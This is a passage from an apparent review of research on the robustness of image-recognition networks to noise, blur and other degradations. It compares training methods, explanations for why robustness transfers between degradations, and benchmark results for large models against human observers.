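The impulse-noise row is the most relevant to the 2018 result, since impulse noise is salt-and-pepper noise in colour. Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise. It also helped with uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how much uniform noise they had to add to a photograph before the network misclassified it. The median amount, given as the length of the noise vector, rose from 39.1 to 74.9.

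Training on Gaussian noise helped much less with degradations other than noise. It raised average accuracy over all fifteen types from 39.2% to 49.4%, but about three fifths of that gain came from the three noise types. On the other twelve types, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy improved on blur and pixelation, did not change on contrast, and fell slightly on fog. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

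These results may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose $\sigma$ by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself, rather than on the four corruption types set aside for tuning. But choosing a single number this way can hardly explain a gain of ten points.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a generator, a second, much smaller network trained to produce the noise that the recognition network handled worst. The two networks trained in alternation. To keep the recognition network from forgetting how to handle earlier noises, a fifth of each batch carried noise from saved versions of the generator. Average accuracy rose to 51.1%, but was 48.9% without the saved versions. Forgetting was therefore a problem even within a single training run, not only when a network learns separate degradations in sequence.

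Jang and colleagues ran a test even closer to the 2018 one. They took VGG-19, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on a mixture of clean photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise. They then tested it on salt-and-pepper images made by the 2018 study's method, and it did much better than an ordinary VGG-19. When they contrast this with the earlier result, they describe the 2018 networks as having trained on Gaussian noise, but that noise was uniform.

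They also collected 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather, such as rain, snow and fog, and 102 of vehicles in clear weather. For this test they trained VGG-19 on all 1,000 categories, with equal numbers of clean photographs and photographs with each of two artificial noises. This network was more accurate than an ordinary VGG-19 in bad weather and equally accurate in clear weather. The advantage was statistically reliable only for photographs that human raters judged moderately or strongly noisy. The test is small and covers eight categories, but it uses real weather, whereas ImageNet-C simulates it.

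### What differed between the experiments

The three studies trained networks on noise but reached different conclusions about whether the benefit carries over. Their methods also differed in several ways.

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| Starting weights | random | trained on ImageNet | trained on ImageNet |
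| Training noise | uniform or salt-and-pepper | Gaussian or speckle | Gaussian |
| Clean colour photographs in training | none for noise specialists, about one in eight for C1 and C2 | half | no, but clean greyscale ones |
| Test of transfer between noises | the other noise, on greyscale images at 30% contrast | ImageNet-C noises, in colour | salt-and-pepper noise, made as in 2018 |
| Test photographs | also in the training set | new | new |

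Rusak and colleagues suggest that noise strength explains the difference, since the 2018 study used "vastly higher noise severities". This is only partly right. The two studies measured noise differently, but dividing the noise's standard deviation by the contrast of the photograph underneath puts them on roughly the same scale. Uniform noise of width $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$, and the 2018 photographs had 30% contrast, so the relative strength is

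$$r = \frac{w/\sqrt{3}}{0.3}$$

For the eight levels in the 2018 study, $r$ ranges from 0 to about 1.7. Five of the levels are below 0.5, the $r$ of Rusak's training noise. The 2018 specialists were therefore trained on plenty of moderate noise and some that was more than three times as strong as Rusak's. The measure is rough because it ignores clipping, which weakens the strongest noises.

The tests also differed in strength. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has an $r$ of 0.38, about the same as the 2018 study's fifth level. The 2018 study's three hardest levels are stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, so some transfer is easier to find on the benchmark.

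Jang's results make noise strength alone a less likely explanation. The Gaussian noise in that training had an $r$ of about 0.67, higher than Rusak's, and the benefit still carried over to salt-and-pepper noise. But there does seem to be an upper limit, because a network that Jang and colleagues trained on noise with an $r$ of about 1.5 learned poorly. The 2018 training included noise above that level.

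Jang and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy images became worse at recognising clean ones, and that adding clean images to the training solved this. But a lack of clean images cannot fully explain the 2018 failure, because C1 and C2 were also trained on ordinary colour photographs and still scored only 11 to 14% on the noise missing from their training.

The starting weights may matter more. Both studies that found transfer began with a network that could already recognise objects in 1,000 categories, while the 2018 networks had to learn objects and noise at the same time, from a fifth of the data. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network from random weights for 120 epochs. It did worse than the pretrained network, but they do not report by how much.

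Another comparison in their paper suggests that the training method matters most for noise. In 2019 Ford and colleagues trained an Inception network from scratch, adding Gaussian noise of varying strength to every photograph. Rusak's team applied their own method to the same kind of network. Averaged over the three ImageNet-C noises, Rusak's method gained about 21 points and Ford's about 4. On the other twelve types of degradation, the gains were about 5 and 4 points.

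None of these studies varied the starting weights, the clean images and the noise strength one at a time, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain. They do show that a convolutional network's robustness to one type of noise can transfer to another. The 2018 failure was therefore specific to a particular way of training and does not show a general limit of such networks.

In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a short commentary published alongside Jang's paper in *PLOS Biology*, Thompson (2021) argues that experiments with only two training noises are "less well suited" to settling how well networks generalise. The 2018 study covered many more kinds of change and found two that look alike to people, but training networks on one did not help them with the other. Thompson thinks human vision probably has additional built-in tendencies that help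 it generalise, which current networks and training methods lack.

Jang and colleagues tested their networks on several untrained degradations, but the results depended on which noise they had used in training. For instance, training on cloud-like noise improved accuracy on high-pass filtered images but lowered it on blurred ones. Still, Jang and Rusak each provide a well-run example of transfer between noises, which is enough to refute the claim that networks can't do it. Thompson also cites Rusak's work as evidence that careful noise training can help with unseen degradations. Rusak's smaller gains on the other twelve degradation types show better than Jang's results how far the benefit extends beyond noise.

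### Noise-trained networks, human behaviour and the brain

A network can be as accurate as people but have difficulty with different photographs. Jang mainly wanted to find out whether noise training makes a network more like a person in such details.

The experiments used two noises. In pixelated Gaussian noise, every pixel varies independently. In Fourier phase-scrambled noise, neighbouring pixels vary together and the result looks like clouds. Jang and colleagues mixed an object image $S$ with a noise image $N$ in proportions set by $w$, which runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the object):

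$$T = w\,S + (1-w)\,N$$

Twenty people saw 800 greyscale photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose from sixteen possible answers. The networks had not trained on any of these photographs. The measure was the value of $w$ at which accuracy reached 50%. A lower value means the observer needs less of the object to recognise it.

| | Pixelated noise | Cloud-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
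| Eight ordinary networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed much less signal in both cases. Cloud-like noise was harder for people, but pixelated noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. This reversal is more informative than the gap in accuracy because it does not depend on how good the networks are overall. In principle, averaging over neighbouring pixels easily reduces pixelated noise, since the random variations partly cancel out, but ordinary networks evidently did not do this well.

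After training on both noises and on clean images, VGG-19 recognised objects at lower values of $w$ than any of the twenty people. Like people, it did worse with cloud-like noise than with pixelated noise. Training changed the network's sensitivity to noise from the fourth of its nineteen layers onward, with larger changes in later layers, but left the first few layers about as sensitive as before.

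In a second experiment, twenty people watched each photograph slowly emerge from pixelated noise and stopped the sequence when they thought they knew the answer. They earned more for correct answers given earlier. Jang and colleagues compared the resulting human threshold for each photograph with the networks' thresholds. They gave the ordinary VGG-19 the same number of extra training epochs on clean images from the sixteen categories, which avoids the confound between the A and B networks of the 2018 study.

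Noise training raised the network's correlation with human thresholds from 0.24 to 0.53, but the noise-trained network still accounted for only about 28% of the variation between photographs ($0.53^2$). When the researchers randomly split the twenty people into two groups, the groups' average thresholds had a correlation of 0.94, so the network leaves much consistent human behaviour unexplained.

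People also used a mouse to paint the parts of each photograph that had helped them. Jang and colleagues compared these with maps of the regions that contributed most to each network's answer. In heavy noise, only the noise-trained network's maps resembled the human ones. Thompson notes that several researchers have questioned whether such maps are valid, so this result deserves less weight than the thresholds.

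The last comparison used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Eight people provided usable data. They saw sixteen photographs, each shown clean, with pixelated noise and with cloud-like noise (48 images in all), and reported whether each object was animate. For every pair of images, the researchers calculated how similar the responses were in a given brain area. They did the same for each layer of the network, then measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed.

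From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the ordinary network did, both in early visual areas and in later areas that respond to whole objects. Thompson considers this finding the study's main new contribution.

People may not become robust to noise in the same way as these networks. The people in the scanner judged at least 95% of the noisy images correctly, while ordinary networks do badly at similar noise levels. Almost any change that helped a network recognise these images might therefore bring its responses closer to the brain's, whatever the mechanism. Jang and colleagues only speculate that human robustness comes partly from learning.

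A follow-up, *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (2025), trained networks on noisy images of either animate or inanimate objects. The networks reached human-level robustness on new images from the category they had trained on, but improved only moderately on the other category. Robustness to noise therefore depends partly on the objects in the training images, even when the noise is the same.

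### Blur training

Blur is common in everyday vision, unlike this kind of noise. Everything looks blurry at the edge of the visual field or when the eye is not focused on it. Training photographs, however, are mostly sharp, and Jang and Tong (2024) suspected that this makes networks rely too much on fine detail. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, they compared ordinary convolutional networks with ones trained on both clear and blurry images.

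*Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* describes one of these networks, a VGG-16 trained on all 1,000 categories, which its experiments needed to model rats' poor eyesight. The software blurred each training photograph with a Gaussian filter whose width was chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, so about a fifth of the images stayed sharp. The paper reports that such training made networks more robust to noise and better models of human vision.

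This transfer runs in the opposite direction from Rusak's, where training on noise helped with blur. It also contrasts with the 2018 result, in which the blur specialist stayed near chance on both types of noise. The 2018 specialist started from random weights and was trained on greyscale images from only sixteen categories. Its images were also blurred by up to 40 pixels, which leaves very little detail in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

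*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) found that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images gave the best tolerance of blur and the most human-like results. Moving from blurred to sharp images during training had little benefit. However, blur training improved the recognition of overall shape only slightly or not at all. The network learned features common to sharp and blurred images but did not combine coarse and fine detail as the human visual cortex does, so a network can tolerate blur without recognising objects the way people do.

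### Passing robustness from one network to another

All of these methods need degraded versions of the training images. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) tried to avoid this by training a "teacher" network on degraded images from one dataset, then using it to guide a "student" that trains only on clean images from another. The teacher can be much smaller than the student and need not be trained on the same categories.

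During training, both networks receive the same batch of clean images from the student's dataset. Each produces a set of internal responses, and some pairs of images produce more similar responses than others. BIRD rewards the student for having the same pattern of similarities as the teacher. Its loss is

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(u, v)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers, $u$ and $v$ are the responses of the teacher and the student, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is a score that is higher when the two patterns of similarity agree. The idea is that a robust teacher groups images by features that survive degradation, and that a student with the same grouping will rely on similar features.

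Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained the teachers on ImageNet-C's fifteen standard degradations, applied to small pictures from CIFAR-10 (ten categories) or CIFAR-100 (a hundred). They trained the students on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNet-C's four extra degradations (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The scores below are for ResNet-18 and cover clean and degraded test images together.

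| Teacher's and student's data | Ordinary student | Learning without Forgetting | BIRD | Clean images, before and after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 76.0%, 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 20.6% | 22.2% | 23.6% | 55.3%, 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 20.6% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 55.3%, 52.3% |

Learning without Forgetting is a lifelong-learning method that keeps a network's internal responses close to those of an earlier, robust version. Simply continuing to train the robust CIFAR-10 network on clean CIFAR-100 images gave 52.0%, no better than an ordinary student, so the network lost its robustness during the new training.

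BIRD had the best average in all nine combinations of network and data, leading the next-best method by between 0.01 and 2.8 points. The improvements of "up to 16%" claimed in the abstract seem to refer to a different measure, the share of the gap that BIRD closes between an ordinary student and one trained directly on degraded images. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, BIRD closed 32.6% of that gap and Learning without Forgetting closed 16.2%. At least two thirds of the possible gain was therefore still missing on average, and the students became two to four points less accurate on clean images.

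In a larger experiment with 432 teacher-student pairs, the best predictor of the students' results was how informative the teacher's internal features remained on degraded images, which alone explained more than half of the variation. A small teacher could also help a much larger student. Using a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10 as the teacher raised the TinyImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-152, a network about 25 times larger, from 24.4% to 28.6%.

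The four held-out types come from the same four families as the other fifteen, so they resemble degradations the teacher has trained on. Speckle noise is closely related to Gaussian and shot noise, and Gaussian blur is very similar to defocus blur. BIRD shows that robustness can pass to a student that never trains on a degraded image. A test like that of C1 and C2, in which the network fails on the missing degradation despite training on a similar one, would be much harder, and Pogoncheff and Beyeler did not run one.

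## Why robustness carries over between some degradations and not others

Rusak's noise training helped with blur and pixelation but not with fog or changes in contrast. Researchers have tried to explain such patterns by whether a degradation disturbs coarse or fine detail, how similar it is to the training images, and whether it destroys texture or shape. Each explanation fits some results, but none explains why robustness fails to carry over between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise.

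### Coarse and fine detail

The spatial frequency of a striped wave pattern is the number of its cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry coarse structure, such as a dark animal against a pale wall, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges. Most of a photograph's energy (the squared strength of its waves) is at low frequencies. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel has the same average energy at every frequency, so as it gets stronger, it hides fine detail well before coarse structure. Blur removes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low ones.

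Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, argued that training on noise makes a network rely less on fine detail, so it should help with degradations that disturb high frequencies and do harm with those that disturb low ones. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on Gaussian noise and with two whose input images were all passed through a fixed filter. One filter removed most high frequencies, and the other was much milder and removed some low frequencies. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on some ImageNet-C degradations, averaged over the five severities.

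| | Ordinary | Trained on Gaussian noise | High frequencies removed | Some low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| Impulse noise | 42% | 68% | 47% | 37% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 42% | 52% | 60% | 35% |
| Pixelation | 58% | 62% | 68% | 52% |
| Contrast | 44% | 36% | 35% | 49% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% | 40% | 65% |

(These scores are higher than Rusak's, probably because Yin's team applied the degradations directly instead of using ImageNet-C's compressed files.)

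Most of the table fits the prediction well. Noise training and removing high frequencies both helped with frosted-glass blur and pixelation but hurt on contrast and fog, while removing low frequencies had the opposite effect on all four. However, noise training can cause a much smaller loss on fog. The loss was 10 points here, where Yin and colleagues added noise to all the training photographs, but only 2 in Rusak's experiment, where half of them stayed clean.

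The impulse-noise row is harder to explain. The filter that removed high frequencies kept only about 4% of frequencies, so it removed about 96% of the energy of any noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Yet it raised accuracy on impulse noise by only 5 points, while noise training raised it by 26. Noise training must therefore do more than teach a network to ignore fine detail.

Ordinary training does little to make a network rely on detail that survives a degradation. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy stayed above 30% when the images looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% when they contained only fine detail that people could hardly see. Both coarse and fine structure predict the label on clean photographs, so a network can use either. It fails when a degradation disturbs the one it depends on.

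Frequency alone does not explain why robustness carries over between some degradations and not others. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added "fog noise", low-frequency random noise that has the same average energy as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency disturbances, as expected. But its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network, and it was also less accurate at all four milder levels.

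Yin and colleagues suspect that low frequencies are a special case because photographs contain so much of their information there. A network can do without fine detail but not coarse structure. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to train, and notes that random low-frequency disturbances destroy the normal statistics of natural images. Frequency is therefore a useful guide to where noise training will help, but training on noise that matches a degradation's frequencies is not enough to protect against it.

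### The frequencies that people use

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured which spatial frequencies people and networks use to recognise objects. Its method, critical band masking, adds noise within a narrow range of frequencies. If the noise makes objects hard to recognise, the person or network must have been using that range.

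Subramanian and colleagues had fourteen people and 76 networks sort greyscale photographs at 20% contrast into the sixteen categories of the 2018 study. They added noise to the photographs in seven frequency bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its upper limit was double its lower one. For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and measured its width at half its height.

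The human curve was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and simple stripes. The networks' curves ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to almost 6, for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. The networks therefore failed with noise at many frequencies that hardly affected people.

People were most sensitive to spatial frequencies of around 28 to 56 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, that octave contains roughly 15% of the energy of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. An observer who used only this octave would avoid most of the noise but also lose much of the photograph.

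However, the width reflects an observer's general tolerance of noise as well as which frequencies they use. A band counted as having no effect if accuracy stayed above 50% even under the strongest noise. An observer who tolerated noise better at all frequencies would fail in fewer bands, and their curve would look narrower. Part of the difference in width between people and networks may therefore come from general robustness rather than from the frequencies they use.

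Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but they tested existing networks and did not build any to check this. One of their own results suggests the opposite, since ResNet-50s trained more strongly against adversarial attacks resisted them better and had wider bands. They also note that adding noise to a band and removing the band give different results in people, so the human curve does not directly predict how well people cope with blur.

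### Similarity to the training images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a more general measure of likeness between the alterations in training and those in the test. They took a network that had trained on ordinary images and recorded the numbers in its last layer before the category scores. Let $h(x)$ be those numbers for image $x$. An alteration $t$ then has an average effect on the network of

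$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

Two alterations count as similar if they shift the network's responses in similar ways, even if their formulas have nothing in common. The distance between a training method and a test degradation is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training method and $c$ runs over random examples of the degradation. The formula uses the closest training alteration instead of the average one because a few good examples can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

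They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations, such as shifting, rotating and solarising an image. For 12 of the 15 standard degradations, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6, so training on closer alterations generally gave lower error. Solarising helped with impulse noise, which also puts bright pixels into an image. Shifting helped with motion blur, because some training images overlaid shifted copies of the same picture.

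This weakens the usual safeguard of excluding the test degradations from training, since the training set can still include similar ones. To find out how much this matters, Mintun and colleagues built a second test from ten degradations that were far from those in ImageNet-C by their measure. They adjusted the strengths so that both tests were about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set |
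|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mixture of simple alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Rusak's generated noise | 48.8% | 53.9% |

Training with patches of Gaussian noise lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the dissimilar set. A version of Rusak's method in which neighbouring pixels vary together lowered it by 9.3 points on ImageNet-C and 3.8 on the dissimilar set. Most of that 3.8-point gain came from a few degradations. Rusak's network did better than the ordinary network on four of the ten and worse on the other six. On one of those six, a checkerboard that covers parts of the image, error rose from 49.4% to 56.9%. The comparison is not exact, because Rusak's network had also trained with different settings.

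Five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from altered training images did not consistently do worse on the second test than on the first, so the second test was not simply harder. They included a vision transformer and a network trained on a large collection of web photographs, some of which may have been degraded. AugMix still lowered the error on the second test by more than 5 points, so training on a broad mixture of alterations can help with quite different degradations.

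The distance measure predicted error poorly for changes in brightness, and it placed blue sample noise far from impulse noise, although the two work in much the same way. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two noises may be far apart because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. The measure is also based on a network trained on clean images, so two degradations that look alike to people may be far apart by this measure.

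Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, avoided the question of what makes degradations alike and measured the transfer itself. They trained one network on degradation 1, another on degradation 2 and a third on clean images only. If $R^{(i)}_j$ is the accuracy of network $i$ on degradation $j$ divided by its accuracy on clean images, with $i=0$ for the clean-trained network, the overlap is

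$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{(1)}_2 - R^{(0)}_2}{R^{(2)}_2 - R^{(0)}_2} + \frac{R^{(2)}_1 - R^{(0)}_1}{R^{(1)}_1 - R^{(0)}_1}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction is the gain on degradation 2 from training on degradation 1, divided by the gain from training on degradation 2 directly. The second swaps the two degradations. A score of 1 means training on either works as well as training on both, and 0 means no average benefit. Because the score averages the two directions, it can hide transfer that works in only one.

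ImageNet-C's three noises overlapped strongly with one another on a hundred ImageNet categories. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped, which fits the frequency explanation because they all damage fine detail. The pattern was very similar for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, two convolutional networks of different designs.

Two other degradations had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One covers the edge of the image with a plain border and the other hides a square inside it. Rusak's network does well on ImageNet-C, but its error relative to AlexNet was 58% with the border and 71% with the square, compared with 53% and 63% for an ordinary ResNet-50. An average over ImageNet-C is therefore a poor guide to robustness to missing parts of an image. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) later used the overlap score to construct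 new benchmarks.

The score shows where robustness carries over but not why. It depends on the training procedure as well as the two degradations, so training with different noise strengths or a different share of clean photographs could change it.

### Texture and shape

Noise and blur can destroy the texture of a cat's fur while leaving the cat's outline visible, so a network that relies on texture should be less robust to them than people are. Training that makes a network rely more on shape should then make it more robust to many degradations at once.

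Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this reliance with pictures in which shape and texture disagree. They made a cat with the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another. ResNet-50 gave Indian elephant a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. The share of such pictures that an observer classifies by shape is called the shape bias. Subramanian and colleagues cite a human shape bias of 99% from this line of work, and found that most of their 76 networks scored between 10% and 20%.

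To reduce ResNet-50's bias toward texture, Geirhos and Michaelis trained it on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the category in these images, so the network learned to rely on shape. The 2018 degradation study mentions this approach as a promising route to general robustness.

Training on stylised images improves robustness. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs classified 45.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly, 6 points more than one trained only on ordinary photographs. The gain was 4.3 points when the noise corruptions were left out of the test. Adding stylised images to Rusak and colleagues' own noise training raised accuracy from 50.4% to 52.6%.

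Stylised training makes the network rely more on shape, but it also gives the network a great variety of altered images. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, which are outline drawings of the training photographs. Edge maps increased the shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness to degradations. The paper suggests that stylisation may work as ordinary data augmentation, with the shape bias as a mostly unrelated by-product.

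This is good evidence that shape bias alone does not make a network robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) cites a similar counterexample, an augmentation method that improved shape bias but not robustness to common degradations. Stylised training also did less well on unfamiliar degradations. It lowered error by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.9 on Mintun's dissimilar set. In Laugros's tests, it made ResNet-50 worse at recognising objects when the image had a border around it. A border leaves most of an object's shape intact, so it should have had little effect on a network that recognised objects by overall shape.

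The texture bias is also disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that testing a network on pictures with conflicting cues forces a choice between the cues and does not show how much the network relies on either one. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much recognition declined. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods and designs, including vision transformers, can greatly reduce this reliance.

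The difference between texture and local shape may not matter much for robustness, because the curve of an ear or the edge of a wheel is also fine detail, and noise can break it up as easily as it hides fur. Among Subramanian's networks, those with narrower frequency bands tended to have a stronger shape bias, and the width of the band alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias. This correlation is across very different networks, so it does not show that narrowing the band would make a network rely on shape.

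### Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise

A short calculation, which does not come from any of the studies, shows that frequency alone cannot explain why training on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper noise in 2018, or the reverse. Uniform noise of width 0.35 has a variance of

$$\frac{0.35^2}{3} \approx 0.041$$

Now suppose that salt-and-pepper noise replaces 16% of the pixels in a mid-grey image. Each replaced pixel moves from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, so the mean squared change is

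$$0.16 \times 0.5^2 = 0.04$$

The two noises then have almost the same strength. Both also change each pixel independently of its neighbours, so each has a flat spectrum, with the same average energy at every frequency. If frequency content determined whether robustness carries over, training on either noise should have protected against the other.

Using real photographs instead of plain grey images makes little difference, because at the study's 30% contrast every pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so the mean squared change is at most 0.044. Replacing pixels also reduces the contrast of the underlying photograph from 30% to about 25%. The study used salt-and-pepper levels of 10% and 20%, not 16%, but its specialists trained on strengths both above and below those compared here.

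The distribution of pixel values does differ. Uniform noise of this width changes nearly every pixel, by up to 0.35, whereas salt-and-pepper noise leaves 84% of pixels unchanged and turns the rest pure black or white. Since a photograph at 30% contrast contains no pure black or white, a network could learn to ignore those pixels and use their neighbours. This would not work against uniform noise, because hardly any pixel keeps its original value.

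It is harder to explain why the network trained on uniform noise failed on salt-and-pepper noise. Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces independent noise of a given variance by the same amount, whatever its distribution, so a network that had learned to average out uniform noise should have coped reasonably well with moderate salt-and-pepper noise. The network trained on uniform noise must have learned something that depended more closely on the values it saw in training, but Geirhos and colleagues did not examine what.

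Rusak's noise generator provides separate evidence that pixel values matter. In its basic form, it chose the noise for each pixel independently, so the noise's effect could not come from patterns across the image. The median noise size needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify a photograph was 16.2, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. Since energy grows with the square of size, the generated noise needed only about a sixth of the energy. However, the results for Gaussian and uniform noise were almost equal, which shows that not every change in the distribution of pixel values matters.

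Robustness can also transfer between degradations that produce different pixel values. Gaussian noise changes every pixel and impulse noise only some of them, yet training on Gaussian noise helped greatly with impulse noise in both Yin's and Rusak's experiments. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all but one of the benchmark's degradations and tested them on the one left out. This test was much like that of C1 and C2, the 2018 networks that trained on everything except one noise. Accuracy on impulse noise was 90%, compared with 54% for an ordinary network. C1 and C2 had done far worse on their missing noise. Yin's networks had trained on other noises at the same severity level as the test, and the benchmark's noise is weaker than the strongest noise in the 2018 tests.

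Laugros's networks started from random weights, as the 2018 ones did, but robustness still carried over between ImageNet-C's noises. This kind of transfer therefore doesn't require prior training on clean photographs, though such training may make it easier. Laugros's better result may be due to the milder noise or to the clean images that made up half of every training batch.

The other two explanations explain the 2018 result no better than frequency does. Both noises destroy texture, so a network that learned to rely on shape under one should have kept that ability under the other. Mintun's distance might separate the two noises, given how it treated bright and dark pixels, but Mintun and colleagues did not measure this pair. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would hold the strength and spectrum of the training noise fixed, change only its distribution of pixel values, and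 repeat the comparison with and without clean photographs.

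## Larger models and datasets compared with people

The networks that people outperformed in 2018 were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Within three years, researchers were training networks on hundreds of millions of images, and vision transformers had become a serious alternative to convolutional networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 old and new networks to find out whether people still outperformed them.

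### The 2021 benchmark

Twelve of the benchmark's 17 image sets use the manipulations from the 2018 study. The other five are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures whose shape and texture belong to different categories. Those five change an image's style more than they weaken its signal, so an average over all 17 sets doesn't measure only robustness to degradations.

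The human data cover 85,120 trials by 90 observers, with four observers for each of the 2018 manipulations. The procedure was the same as in 2018, with each image shown for 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues collected new data even for the old manipulations because the earlier study had shown different photographs to different observers, so its data could not be used to check whether two people fail on the same photograph.

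They also removed two weaknesses of the 2018 comparison. People and networks now received the same 224 by 224 pixels, and a network's score for "dog" was the average of its probabilities for the dog breeds instead of their sum.

### Data, architecture and training objective

The table gives accuracy averaged over the 17 sets. The average leaves out the mildest level of each manipulation, which barely tests robustness, and any level at which people scored below 20%.

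| Network | Design | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional | 1.3 million | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 | convolutional | 14 million | 65.4% |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | convolutional | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ViT-S | small transformer | 1.3 million | 57.9% |
| ViT-L | large transformer | 1.3 million | 70.6% |
| ViT-L | large transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
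| CLIP | transformer | 400 million | 70.8% |
| Noisy Student | convolutional | 300 million | 82.9% |

ViT-L trained on 14 million images was slightly more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student was far more accurate. The best networks beat people on 12 of the 17 test sets, including uniform noise, low contrast, rotation and all three eidolon tests. People were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures with conflicting cues, and blur. Blur was the only one of the twelve 2018 manipulations where people stayed ahead. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time.

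ResNet-50 gives the clearest evidence about training data, because its design stayed the same while the data changed. Its accuracy was almost 12 points higher when it was trained on 940 million images instead of 1.3 million. The two training sets also differ in where their images and labels came from, so the number of images may not be the only cause.

A ResNet-50 four times the usual width also reached 67.7% without extra data. It was trained on ImageNet alone using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network without labels by making it respond similarly to differently altered copies of the same photograph. The extra width helped, since SimCLR on a network of normal width reached 59.6%.

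Data augmentation explains SimCLR's robustness better than learning without labels does. SimCLR's training alters photographs by cropping, colour changes and blur. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on the same alterations with ordinary labels were equally robust. The other five self-supervised networks were no more robust than standard ones.

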